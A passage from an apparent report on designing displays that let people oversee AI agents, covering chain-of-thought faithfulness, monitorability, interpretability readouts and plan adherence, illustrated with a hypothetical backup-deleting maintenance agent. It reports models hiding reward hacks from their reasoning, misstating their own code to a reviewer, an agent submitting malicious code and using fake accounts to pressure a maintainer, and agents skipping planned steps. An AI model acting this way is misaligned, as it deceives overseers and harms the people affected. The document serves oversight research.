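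The number of reasons also depends on how the designer divides the goals. If the designer splits speed into "finishes sooner" and "less waiting for customers", worth three points each, the decision stays the same but the smallest sufficient set now contains two reasons. Splitting data safety into two losses of two points each would make the strongest reason against the decision look half as serious. This is an argument for taking the goals from the operator's goal tree, where "keep the data recoverable" is a single goal.

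Overlapping inputs cause a similar problem for attribution. Suppose a monitoring alert and the agent's own command both report that the disk is 96% full. In a step-by-step replay, whichever report comes first gets a high score, and the other gets almost none. If the software instead removes one report at a time, the probability of the deletion hardly changes because the other report is still there. Each report then looks unimportant, although removing both would have prevented the deletion.

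Qian and colleagues calculate two scores for each sentence that together can reveal such duplicates. The first measures how far the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed, and the second measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself. A duplicate scores low on the first and high on the second, but the researchers add the scores, which hides this pattern. A display could keep the scores separate, or it could group the duplicates, test the effect of removing them together, and show them as one factor, such as "disk nearly full (two sources)".

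Factors can be correlated without being the same. If the oldest backups are also the largest, a record of past deletions may not show whether the agent selects files by age or by size. To find out, the engineer would need a case where the two don't coincide, such as a small old file.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people understand an agent. The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, were not studying computer science and had not taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

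Each participant saw one of four displays. One group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars instead, which split the expected future score of each attack by type of reward. The fourth group saw both the maps and the bars. At every decision point, participants first predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

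People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Analyzed separately, reward bars had a significant benefit, but the benefit of saliency maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The two explanations also helped people notice different things. Only eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent was "paranoid", meaning that it expected large penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. The agent had sometimes acted at random while learning to predict rewards, so its predictions still included penalties for accidental attacks on allies that it no longer made. This was hard to see from its behaviour, because it appeared never to attack an ally if it had another option. By contrast, 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to destruction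 had seen saliency maps.

Better descriptions didn't lead to reliably better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved with practice. At three of the 14 decision points, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some participants tried to take everything they had seen into account, when the right guess was that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

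This suggests that a display should make reward bars available when someone studies an agent's priorities, but shouldn't show every explanation during live monitoring. The participants had up to eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than the maintenance engineer would have to stop a deletion. They also couldn't overrule the agent, so the study doesn't show whether reasons help people reject a bad action.

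### RoboLeader: reasons and overreliance

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this in two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory. (Chen also led the work on the SAT model.) In each experiment, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions about the situation. An agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three missions. Six were wrong, and participants could reject them based on the map and messages from their commander.

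The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into three groups of 20:

- The first group saw only the recommendation.
- The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb.
- The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report behind it.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the proposed alternative, and RoboLeader's reasons listed each hazard with a high, medium or low weight. The table gives the average number of mistakes per person:

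| | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: correct recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2: wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: correct recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

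In the first experiment, giving the reason cut acceptance of wrong recommendations (overreliance) by about two thirds, without significantly increasing workload, decision time or rejections of good advice. This is probably because the reason showed participants what to check. Someone who read "potential IED" (a roadside bomb) could look for a message from the commander that the threat had cleared. Similarly, "the disk is 96% full" gives the maintenance engineer something to check, unlike "this is the best option".

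Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, and list as a limitation that they never told participants how to use the age. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can't handle more than one reason, and better evidence against showing a number without explaining what it means. If the maintenance agent's disk measurement is four hours old, the display should also show whether the disk could have changed much since then.

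People who saw the reason alone made the fewest of these mistakes, but they did not trust RoboLeader the most. On a scale from 12 to 84, they rated their trust at 54.4, compared with 61.6 for people who also saw the report's age. The group with no reasons rated it at 58.6, which did not differ significantly from 54.4. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust rating would have picked one that led to more than twice as many wrong acceptances as showing the reason alone.

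In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference. People who saw only the recommendation accepted just one wrong recommendation on average, so there was little left to improve. Information about the alternative route had apparently provided much of the benefit that reasons provided in the first experiment. In a dissertation on the same two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) concludes that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from ambiguous reasoning.

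But the richer map did not make people better at the task overall. Participants who saw it made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14 to 16 in the first experiment, and took about three to five seconds longer to decide. They were more willing to overrule the agent whether it was right or wrong, so they rejected far more correct recommendations. One possible cause is that Wright and colleagues told participants in the first experiment that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, whereas those in the second could see hazards on it.

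The better display therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does. Rejecting a good route might delay a convoy, while accepting a bad one might lead it into an ambush. When the maintenance agent asks to delete backups, an unnecessary refusal wastes 40 minutes and a mistaken approval could mean losing the customer database, so the engineer should accept some extra refusals. When the agent asks to restart a test server, either mistake wastes a few minutes, so extra refusals would only slow the work.

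## Whether the reasons shown are the real ones

An approval request can give a sensible reason that played no part in the agent's choice. Suppose the maintenance agent asks to delete old backups and writes that the disk is 96% full. It would have proposed the same deletion on a half-empty disk, because it had read an old script that clears the backup directory every month. The engineer might respond by buying a larger disk, and next month the agent would ask to delete the backups again.

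A stated reason is faithful if it in fact drove the decision. Whether it is true is a separate matter:

| Stated reason | Is it true? | Did it drive the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The disk is 96% full" | Yes | Yes |
| "Another backup exists" | No, but the agent believed it | Yes |
| "These files are over a year old" | Yes | No, the agent would have deleted newer files too |
| "You asked me to clear this directory" | No | No |

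The engineer can catch the second reason by looking for the other backup. The third is harder to catch because the dates on the files confirm it.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can also mislead by leaving something out. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, treats a chain of thought as fully faithful only if it includes every significant part of the underlying reasoning.

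### Two ways to test a reason

The direct test is to rerun the decision with the named factor changed, as with the factors that a saliency map highlights. A language model can respond differently each time, so the engineer would need many runs, some with a full disk and some with a half-empty one:

effect = share of runs with a deletion (disk 96% full) − share of runs with a deletion (disk half empty)

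If the agent deletes the backups in 84 of 100 runs with the full disk and 80 of 100 with the half-empty one, the effect is only 4 percentage points. If it deletes them in only 5 of 100 runs with the half-empty disk, the disk mattered a great deal. A small effect doesn't quite prove that the stated reason was false. To check, the engineer would also have to remove the full disk and the old script together, as with overlapping inputs.

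The other test starts from an influence that researchers plant themselves, and checks whether the agent's reasoning reveals it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses four tests of this kind from earlier research. The planted influences are:

- a hint at the answer to a science question
- an instruction that gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose
- stored information about the user that can sway the model's advice
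- a suggestion that pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgement.

A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning but not the final answer and must judge whether the influence affected the response. For the maintenance agent, researchers could add a note to a file saying that the backup directory is safe to clear. They should count only runs where the note changed the agent's actions, since an agent that ignored the note has no reason to mention it.

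*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). Reasoning can be informative about one but not the other. For example, the maintenance agent might list every directory it compared but never mention the note that determined its choice.

Neither test can show that an agent's stated reasons are always the real ones. Researchers can only change or plant influences they have thought of, and an agent that mentions hints in a quiz may still leave a colleague's angry message about slow updates out of its stated reasons.

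### When training rewards reasoning for how it looks

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. No production model came out of the run.

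*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see how these figures fit together, imagine 100 shortcuts at the start and suppose that their number also grew by 26%. (The report measured features that go with shortcuts, so this is only an illustration.)

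| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model would be taking more shortcuts than before, including about four times as many that it didn't mention. But someone who relied on its reasoning would conclude that shortcuts had become slightly rarer, and someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would see what looked like a huge improvement.

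In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, but the comparison covers only two runs. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training a model to look good on a display can make the display uninformative in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers can use people's interactions with an agent to train it further. Suppose the maintenance agent's developer rewarded it whenever an engineer approved a request. The agent could get more approvals by proposing safer deletions or by writing more reassuring requests, and the training would reward both. Eventually, a request to delete the only backups might read just like a request to delete temporary files. The developer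 would do better to grade the agent on what happened to the data, and not on the text that operators see.

Even that may not keep the reasoning informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that reasoning can also become less informative when rewards fail to capture what the developer wanted. The paper cites earlier work on a more basic problem. One model writes both the reasoning and the output, so training that rewards the output can change the reasoning too.

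*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports unfaithful reasoning in open models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from the way it wrote before this training. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described honest work on the problem. A plausible explanation is that the penalty preserved the old style of reasoning after the behaviour had changed.

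### How much written reasoning still reveals

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning has been an important part of that evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties AISI found to be weakening are weakening faster than they expected.

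Monitoring is easier when a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem, but models now need to do this less. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can also evade monitoring?"), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

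Both times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems differ from server maintenance, but an engineer can usually decide which directory to clear in well under 40 minutes. A model that can make such a decision without written reasoning may write very little about it, or may give reasons that played no part in the decision.

AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

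Greater ability to control reasoning also doesn't consistently lead to reasoning that reveals less. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used. However, a model can have this ability before anyone measures it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

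AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. When several fail, the earliest failure shows where monitoring broke down. This matters for a display because a clearer layout or a more attentive engineer can't recover a decisive reason that the agent never wrote.

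Information can also be lost between the model and the display. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered both the full text and summaries written by a model, but some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, omitted the reasoning by default. A display that shows a summary should label it as one, because a summariser can leave out a doubt that the agent wrote down.

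### Translating internal activity into text

If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, people can try to read its internal activity instead. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed its priorities. The team had long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work, and now puts more effort into safety tools that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. The update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

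The probes in TalkTuner detect attributes chosen in advance, such as the user's gender. A tool that translates activations into text can reveal things nobody thought to check for. For the maintenance agent, the tool's output might mention the old script while the agent's written reasoning mentions only the disk.

One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry gives how much one number would change if another changed slightly. To build the lens, researchers calculate these tables at many positions in text and average them. This gives a fixed calculation for each layer that turns the layer's activations into a list of words.

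Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions contribute very noisy tables, which corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. Another step filters out spurious words. The new lens found the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning more reliably, but these are early results, which the team compares to a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting.

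Anthropic builds monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate the models' activity into text. When its researchers investigate incidents, they often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which factors in its surroundings drove the decision.

Lindsey's team nevertheless says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Noise, as in the Jacobian lens, can make a readout wrong. A readout is also hard to verify, because there is no correct translation to compare it with and a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. As with a probe, even an accurate readout of "script" doesn't show that the script affected the deletion.

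Researchers could also test a readout by planting the false note about the backup directory, then checking whether the note appears in the readout in the runs where it changed the agent's action. Until a tool does well on many such tests, a display could use it to flag actions for closer review, but should not let an action through just because the readout seems harmless.

### What a display can check without the agent

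Mitchell and colleagues argue that keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Two sources make this possible without any access to the model's activations. An action log records which commands ran and what they returned. The state of the system shows what is there now. Ordinary software can compare the agent's summary with both:

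| Agent's summary | Action log | System state | What the display can report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Copied the backups, then deleted the originals" | The copy failed; the deletion ran | No copy in the other storage | The backups are gone |
| "Installed the update" | The installer ran without errors | The server still runs the old version | The update did not take effect |
| "Searched for another backup and found one" | No search | Another backup exists | The backup exists, but the agent did not search for it |

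The second error is visible only in the system's state and the third only in the log, so a display needs to show both. In the third case, the agent can't have based its decision on a search it never ran. A log can therefore rule out some stated reasons, though it can't show which reason was the real one.

The software that carries out the commands has to write the log, and the agent must have no way to edit it. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, call real tools with wrong inputs or misrepresent what a tool returned. A log that the agent writes could contain the same errors.

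The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how easily a reviewer can go wrong without such a comparison. The reviewer tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of them looked so honest that the reviewer suspected a fault in the grader. On closer inspection, the reviewer found that the model had misstated some of the numbers in its own code by enough to change what the solutions did. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, but anyone can repeat this kind of check by reading the code.

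Sources can look independent when they are not. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which the agents had internet access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which code to accept. AISI reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

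The maintainer had the same job as someone who handles approval requests, despite not being the agent's operator. The agent supplied both the request and what looked like an outside opinion on it. Something similar could happen at the company with the web service. If the maintenance agent can write to the ticket system and the team chat, it may have written both a ticket asking for the deletion and a message supporting it. The display should mark any text that the agent wrote or could have changed, and should not count that text as confirmation.

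The model might have attacked because it assumed that the target was part of the exercise. AISI in effect tested this explanation when it later replayed the scenario. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the explanation, although the model may not have believed what it was told. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so its stated judgement was a poor guide to what it would do.

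Before resuming its riskiest cybersecurity tests, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The internet controls do not depend on anyone judging the agent's reasons correctly.

### Can an unfaithful reason still help?

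To decide on one deletion, the engineer mainly needs a justification, and a reason that isn't the real one can provide it. Suppose the agent writes that a tested backup exists, and the backup system confirms this. Even if the monthly script actually caused the request, the stated reason was still useful because it pointed the engineer to a fact, much as RoboLeader's reasons probably did.

There is also evidence that imperfect reasoning can be useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* left open whether the model's reasoning was fully faithful, but found that an ordinary language model was much better at detecting shortcuts in coding tasks when it read that reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The result dates from early 2025, and the advantage may have shrunk as models have become more capable of solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

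It makes sense to treat alarming and reassuring reasoning differently. If the maintenance agent writes that it will switch off a safety check to finish on time, the engineer should stop it, whether or not that sentence fully explains its behavior. If the agent writes nothing worrying, the engineer has learned much less. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the actions look normal and the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

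Checking an agent's reason gives limited protection, because the agent chooses what the engineer checks. For example, the agent may cite a tested backup that exists but lacks the last three months of orders. A display avoids this problem if it always shows the facts from the operator's goal tree, including the date of the newest backup, whatever reason the agent gives. Some reasons, such as "this is the cleanest solution", give the engineer nothing to check.

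An unfaithful reason can therefore help someone decide on a single approval, but not on a standing permission, because the script will still be there next month. Before anyone lets the agent delete backups without asking, they should rerun the decision with a half-empty disk to see whether the agent still deletes them.

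## What the agent will do next

Knowing why the agent deleted the backups doesn't tell the engineer what it will do in the next hour. Suppose the maintenance agent is about to update twelve live servers one after another, and the engineer has a meeting in ten minutes. The engineer wants to know whether anything will go wrong, or need a decision, during the meeting. The answer can take four forms:

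| Form | What it is | Example | How it can turn out wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Copy the backups, delete the originals, install the update, restart | The agent does something else |
| Conditional plan | What the agent will do if something happens | If a server fails to restart twice, put the old version back | A server fails and the agent does something else |
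| Projection | What the agent expects to follow | Each server will be offline for two minutes | The restart takes twenty minutes |
| Prediction of the agent | What someone else expects the agent to do | It will skip the copy, as it did in three of its last ten updates | The agent behaves differently this time |

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still take the website offline for hours because its projection was wrong. Conditional plans are the hardest to check by watching, because if every server restarts, the engineer doesn't see what the agent does when one fails to restart. The engineer could find out by making a restart fail on the test copy.

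People can predict what an agent will do, as when study participants guessed which target a game-playing agent would attack. Software can also predict it by counting what the agent did in earlier runs. The engineer can learn from such a prediction that the agent may not keep to its own plan. The SAT model covers the agent's own plans and projections, but not predictions that people or other software make about the agent.

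### Choosing between two plans: the IMPACT experiments

IMPACT was a US military project on agents that help one person direct several uncrewed vehicles. In two of its experiments, participants managed six simulated vehicles, two each in the air, on the ground and on the water. A commander sent the participants missions, and for each mission an agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as a backup.

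The agent's recommendation, Plan A, was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three, the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as a change in what the commander wanted. Someone who always accepted Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time.

The earlier experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), compared a basic display of the plans with one that added the agent's reasoning and one that added both its reasoning and its projections, including their uncertainty. Participants accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones with either of the fuller displays than with the basic one, and they did best with the display that included projections. Neither workload nor response time increased significantly.

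The next experiment, with 53 students, separated projections from uncertainty. All participants saw the basic information and the reasoning, and the displays differed in what they added:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones | Best with projections and uncertainty; significantly better than with neither |
| Response time | Longest with projections and uncertainty; significantly longer than with neither |
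| Workload | No significant difference |
| Trust in the agent's analysis of information | Highest with projections and uncertainty |
| Trust in the agent's suggestions | Highest with projections alone |
| Ease of use, as participants rated it | Highest with projections alone, lowest once uncertainty was added |

The clear improvement in decisions was with both additions compared with neither. This is good evidence for using the two together, but it doesn't show how much the uncertainty contributed by itself.

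The split in trust makes sense for an agent that was wrong in three of eight missions. A person who sees what the agent doesn't know may think better of its analysis but be more careful about following its advice.

Projections probably helped because participants could compare them with what only they knew. They could help in the same way with the maintenance agent. If the display shows that the last server will restart at 12:20, an engineer who knows that a big sale starts at noon can see the conflict, even though nobody told the agent about the sale. The engineer could not see it from the plan alone, which is just "update twelve servers".

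### The robot that carries supplies

The same line of research studied the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its first experiment found almost no benefit from projections. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups of 15, who monitored the robot on different displays:

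- The first group saw coloured icons for the current state of four resources, including the battery and communications.
- The second also saw areas of the map that would help or endanger the robot, such as smooth ground or possible shelling.
- The third also saw a second set of icons for the resources the robot expected to have at the end of its route. The opacity of each area showed whether the information about it was certain.

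The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the four questions used to compare them all. The second and third groups didn't differ significantly on a longer set of questions either, and workload was similar across all the displays.

However, the questions were poorly suited to testing projections. Participants had to say, for example, which resources were green, which hazard the robot had last passed through and why a resource had fallen. No question covered the robot's future state, so a participant who had learned it from the display would have gained no points for knowing it.

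In a later experiment, reported in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot, and used four versions of its display in turn. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display included projections.

They also understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included projections than when it showed the reasoning alone. Projections can help explain a robot's choices. For instance, a forecast that the battery will be nearly empty on arrival makes it easier to see why a robot has chosen the shorter route. The improvement was modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Workload again stayed the same.

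The fourth version also showed uncertainty, as a coloured aura around icons on the map. Awareness did not improve further, and trust fell slightly but not significantly.

### When does it help to show uncertainty?

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments. In both, trust rose as displays revealed more about the agent, but rose no further when they also showed uncertainty. This is not necessarily a fault, since raising trust is not the aim.

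The effect on performance is less consistent. Besides IMPACT, the 2018 review of the squad robot cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with an automated classifier. Showing them the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the result increased correct identifications and trust, but also slowed decisions and raised workload.

One likely explanation for the mixed results is that showing uncertainty helps people who have a choice to make. The IMPACT participants could switch to Plan B, and Helldin's participants could reject a classification. The people monitoring the squad robot only answered questions about it, so they had no decision to make.

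The designs also differed, and this could explain some of the results. IMPACT showed uncertainty in both graphics and text, but the researchers didn't test which of them helped. These are some of the options for the maintenance agent:

| Way of showing uncertainty | Example | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fading or an aura | A faded icon for a server that the agent hasn't checked | Quick to see | Doesn't show what is uncertain or by how much |
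| Percentage | "5% chance that a restart fails" | Easy to compare with a limit | Looks exact even if it comes from two failures |
| Range | "Finished between 11:40 and 12:20" | Shows whether a deadline is at risk | Hides how likely the extremes are |
| Assumption and consequence | "Assumes nobody is editing the database. If someone is, they lose their changes" | Gives the operator something to check | Takes longer to read |

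The last option is closest to the reasons that helped people reject RoboLeader's bad advice, because it points to a fact. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built and tested Waypoint, a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans that includes a version of this option. The agent must list the assumptions behind its plan and mark whether each comes from the code, a named outside source, a check it will make later, or nothing. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent must link it to a later check or write what will happen if the assumption is false.

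Developers rated their own ability to judge a plan's assumptions at 3.81 out of 5 with Waypoint and 3.13 with their coding agent's ordinary planning mode. These ratings apply to Waypoint as a whole and don't measure how many false assumptions the developers found.

### Plans that wait for a condition

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe Mallard, an agent that plans instructions for aircraft using rules drawn from expert controllers. It builds its plans from units with three parts:

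planned action = (trigger, action, completion)

The trigger is the condition for starting an action, and the completion condition shows whether the action has worked. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other along the same route. Mallard can move each into a parallel lane and return them to the route once they have passed each other. The return depends on their positions rather than a set time, so the plan still makes sense if the wind delays one of them.

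The maintenance agent could plan its deletion in the same form:

- **Trigger:** someone has successfully restored the database from the copied backups.
- **Action:** delete the originals.
- **Completion:** the disk has at least 10 GB free.

An engineer returning from the meeting could then see what the agent is waiting for. If the deletion runs but the disk stays full, ordinary software can detect that the step didn't work. Mallard uses completion conditions this way to detect, for example, that a pilot has been slow to respond.

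Before issuing an instruction, Mallard simulates the traffic up to an hour ahead, with different winds and delays. It also simulates 15 minutes in which radio contact fails and the aircraft receive no further instructions. A similar projection could show the operator of a maintenance agent what would happen if the agent stopped. A message such as "If you pause now, five servers will run the new version, six the old one, and one will stay offline" would help the operator decide whether to pause immediately or wait two minutes.

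Mallard replans every few seconds, which could make a display of its plans hard to follow. But it changes only the part of a plan that causes a conflict, and after moving an aircraft to the right, it can't move that aircraft back to the left until the conflict has passed. Kent and colleagues introduced this restriction to stop the agent from switching between incompatible solutions, but it should also keep the display steadier.

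The simulator draws the intended routes on a radar screen. Each instruction is also linked to what triggered it and to the manoeuvre it belongs to, so an everyday display could show only the routes and give the reasoning on request. Such a display has not yet been tested with controllers. UK controllers have walked through Mallard's decisions in preliminary reviews, and the agent has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, but neither shows whether a controller could supervise the agent well.

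### Why a language model's plan is less binding

Mallard's program issues each instruction in its plan when the conditions for it are met. A language-model agent usually has its plan only as text, which the model reads along with everything else. As the task goes on, error messages and file contents also affect the agent's next step and can weaken the plan's influence on it.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and validate the change. Agents skipped phases, changed their order and added others. On a harder set of bugs, they followed the various plans 13% less closely on average.

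Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures and helped the agents fix more bugs. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* similarly kept the plan visible throughout the work because they didn't trust the agent to remember it.

The four models in the bug-fixing study were small or are now dated, and the plan came from the researchers' instructions, not from the agent. Current models may keep to their own plans better. But agents follow written instructions inconsistently in real projects too. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 code changes that agents made in 268 public projects where developers had written standing instructions for them, and reports that the agents complied 59.8% of the time on average.

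That average describes few of the instructions well, because agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never. The agent's record on a particular instruction may therefore predict its behaviour much better than the agent's overall score does. If the maintenance agent has ignored "test the backup first" in every earlier run, the display could show this next to the same step in today's plan.

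Liu and colleagues also combined three measures into a score for how closely a run follows its plan:

- **Coverage:** the share of planned phases that occur.
- **Order:** the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity:** the number of planned phases, divided by that number plus the kinds of phases the agent added.

score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

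A display should name the missing step instead of showing a score, because a dangerous omission and a minor one can score the same. Suppose the maintenance agent plans to copy the backups, delete the originals, install the update and test the website. If it skips the copy but does the rest in order, coverage and order are both 3/4 and fidelity is 1, so the score is about 0.83. The score is the same if it makes the copy but skips the website test. Skipping the copy could destroy the customer database, while the engineer can make up for the skipped test by opening the website.

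A departure from the plan can also be an improvement. When a bug was easy, one of the models, GPT-5 mini, often skipped the test that reproduces it. The model followed the plan more closely when the bug was hard. In some other runs, agents following the plan wrote a faulty test and kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped that test and fixed the bug.

### Treating the plan as the work

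Developers may rely on plans more than this evidence justifies. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers reviewing finished work often treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. The researchers quote or name five of their 17 participants on this point. One participant looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what the agent did in between.

This saves a lot of reading. The developers rarely watched their agents live either, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave them small tasks that finished quickly. A departure from the plan is also easier to spot in the result of a small task. The shortcut becomes riskier in longer work. One participant described how an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one in another part of the project.

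Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners before building Waypoint. One barely reviewed finished code after reading the plan, while another spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Either approach can work if the part that gets attention is reliable enough. In a team, however, the work may not get checked properly by anyone, because the person approving the plan may count on a careful code review while the reviewer counts on the approved plan.

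### Marking departures from an approved plan

To reveal a departure, the display has to keep the plan that the operator approved. If it shows only the agent's latest plan, the agent can drop "copy the backups" from the list, and every remaining step will still end up with a tick beside it. Software can instead save the approved version and compare it with the action log:

| Approved step | Action log | What the display can show |
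| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the backups to other storage | No copy, and the agent has proposed the deletion | **Skipped:** no copy exists |
| Delete files in the "old backups" directory | The proposed command deletes the directory above it | **Changed:** the command would delete more than the plan allows |
| Install the update on server 1 | Nothing yet | Not started |
| None | The agent opened a port in the firewall | **Added:** not in the approved plan |

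The first two rows are most useful before the deletion runs. The display also needs a record that the copy must come first. Without it, a skipped step would look the same as one the agent hasn't reached. The approved step has to be specific, because a command that deletes the wrong directory would still match a vague one.

Waypoint addresses the last problem by ending each phase of a plan with conditions that are either met or not. Where possible, the agent must name the command that will test a condition and the expected result. It must leave to a person any condition that needs human judgement, such as whether a page looks right.

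Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. The agents followed 31 of the 33 requirements that developers had added to the Waypoint plans during review, and 11 of the 18 they had added to the ordinary plans. Most of the seven missed requirements in the ordinary plans were for tests or final checks that the agents never ran.

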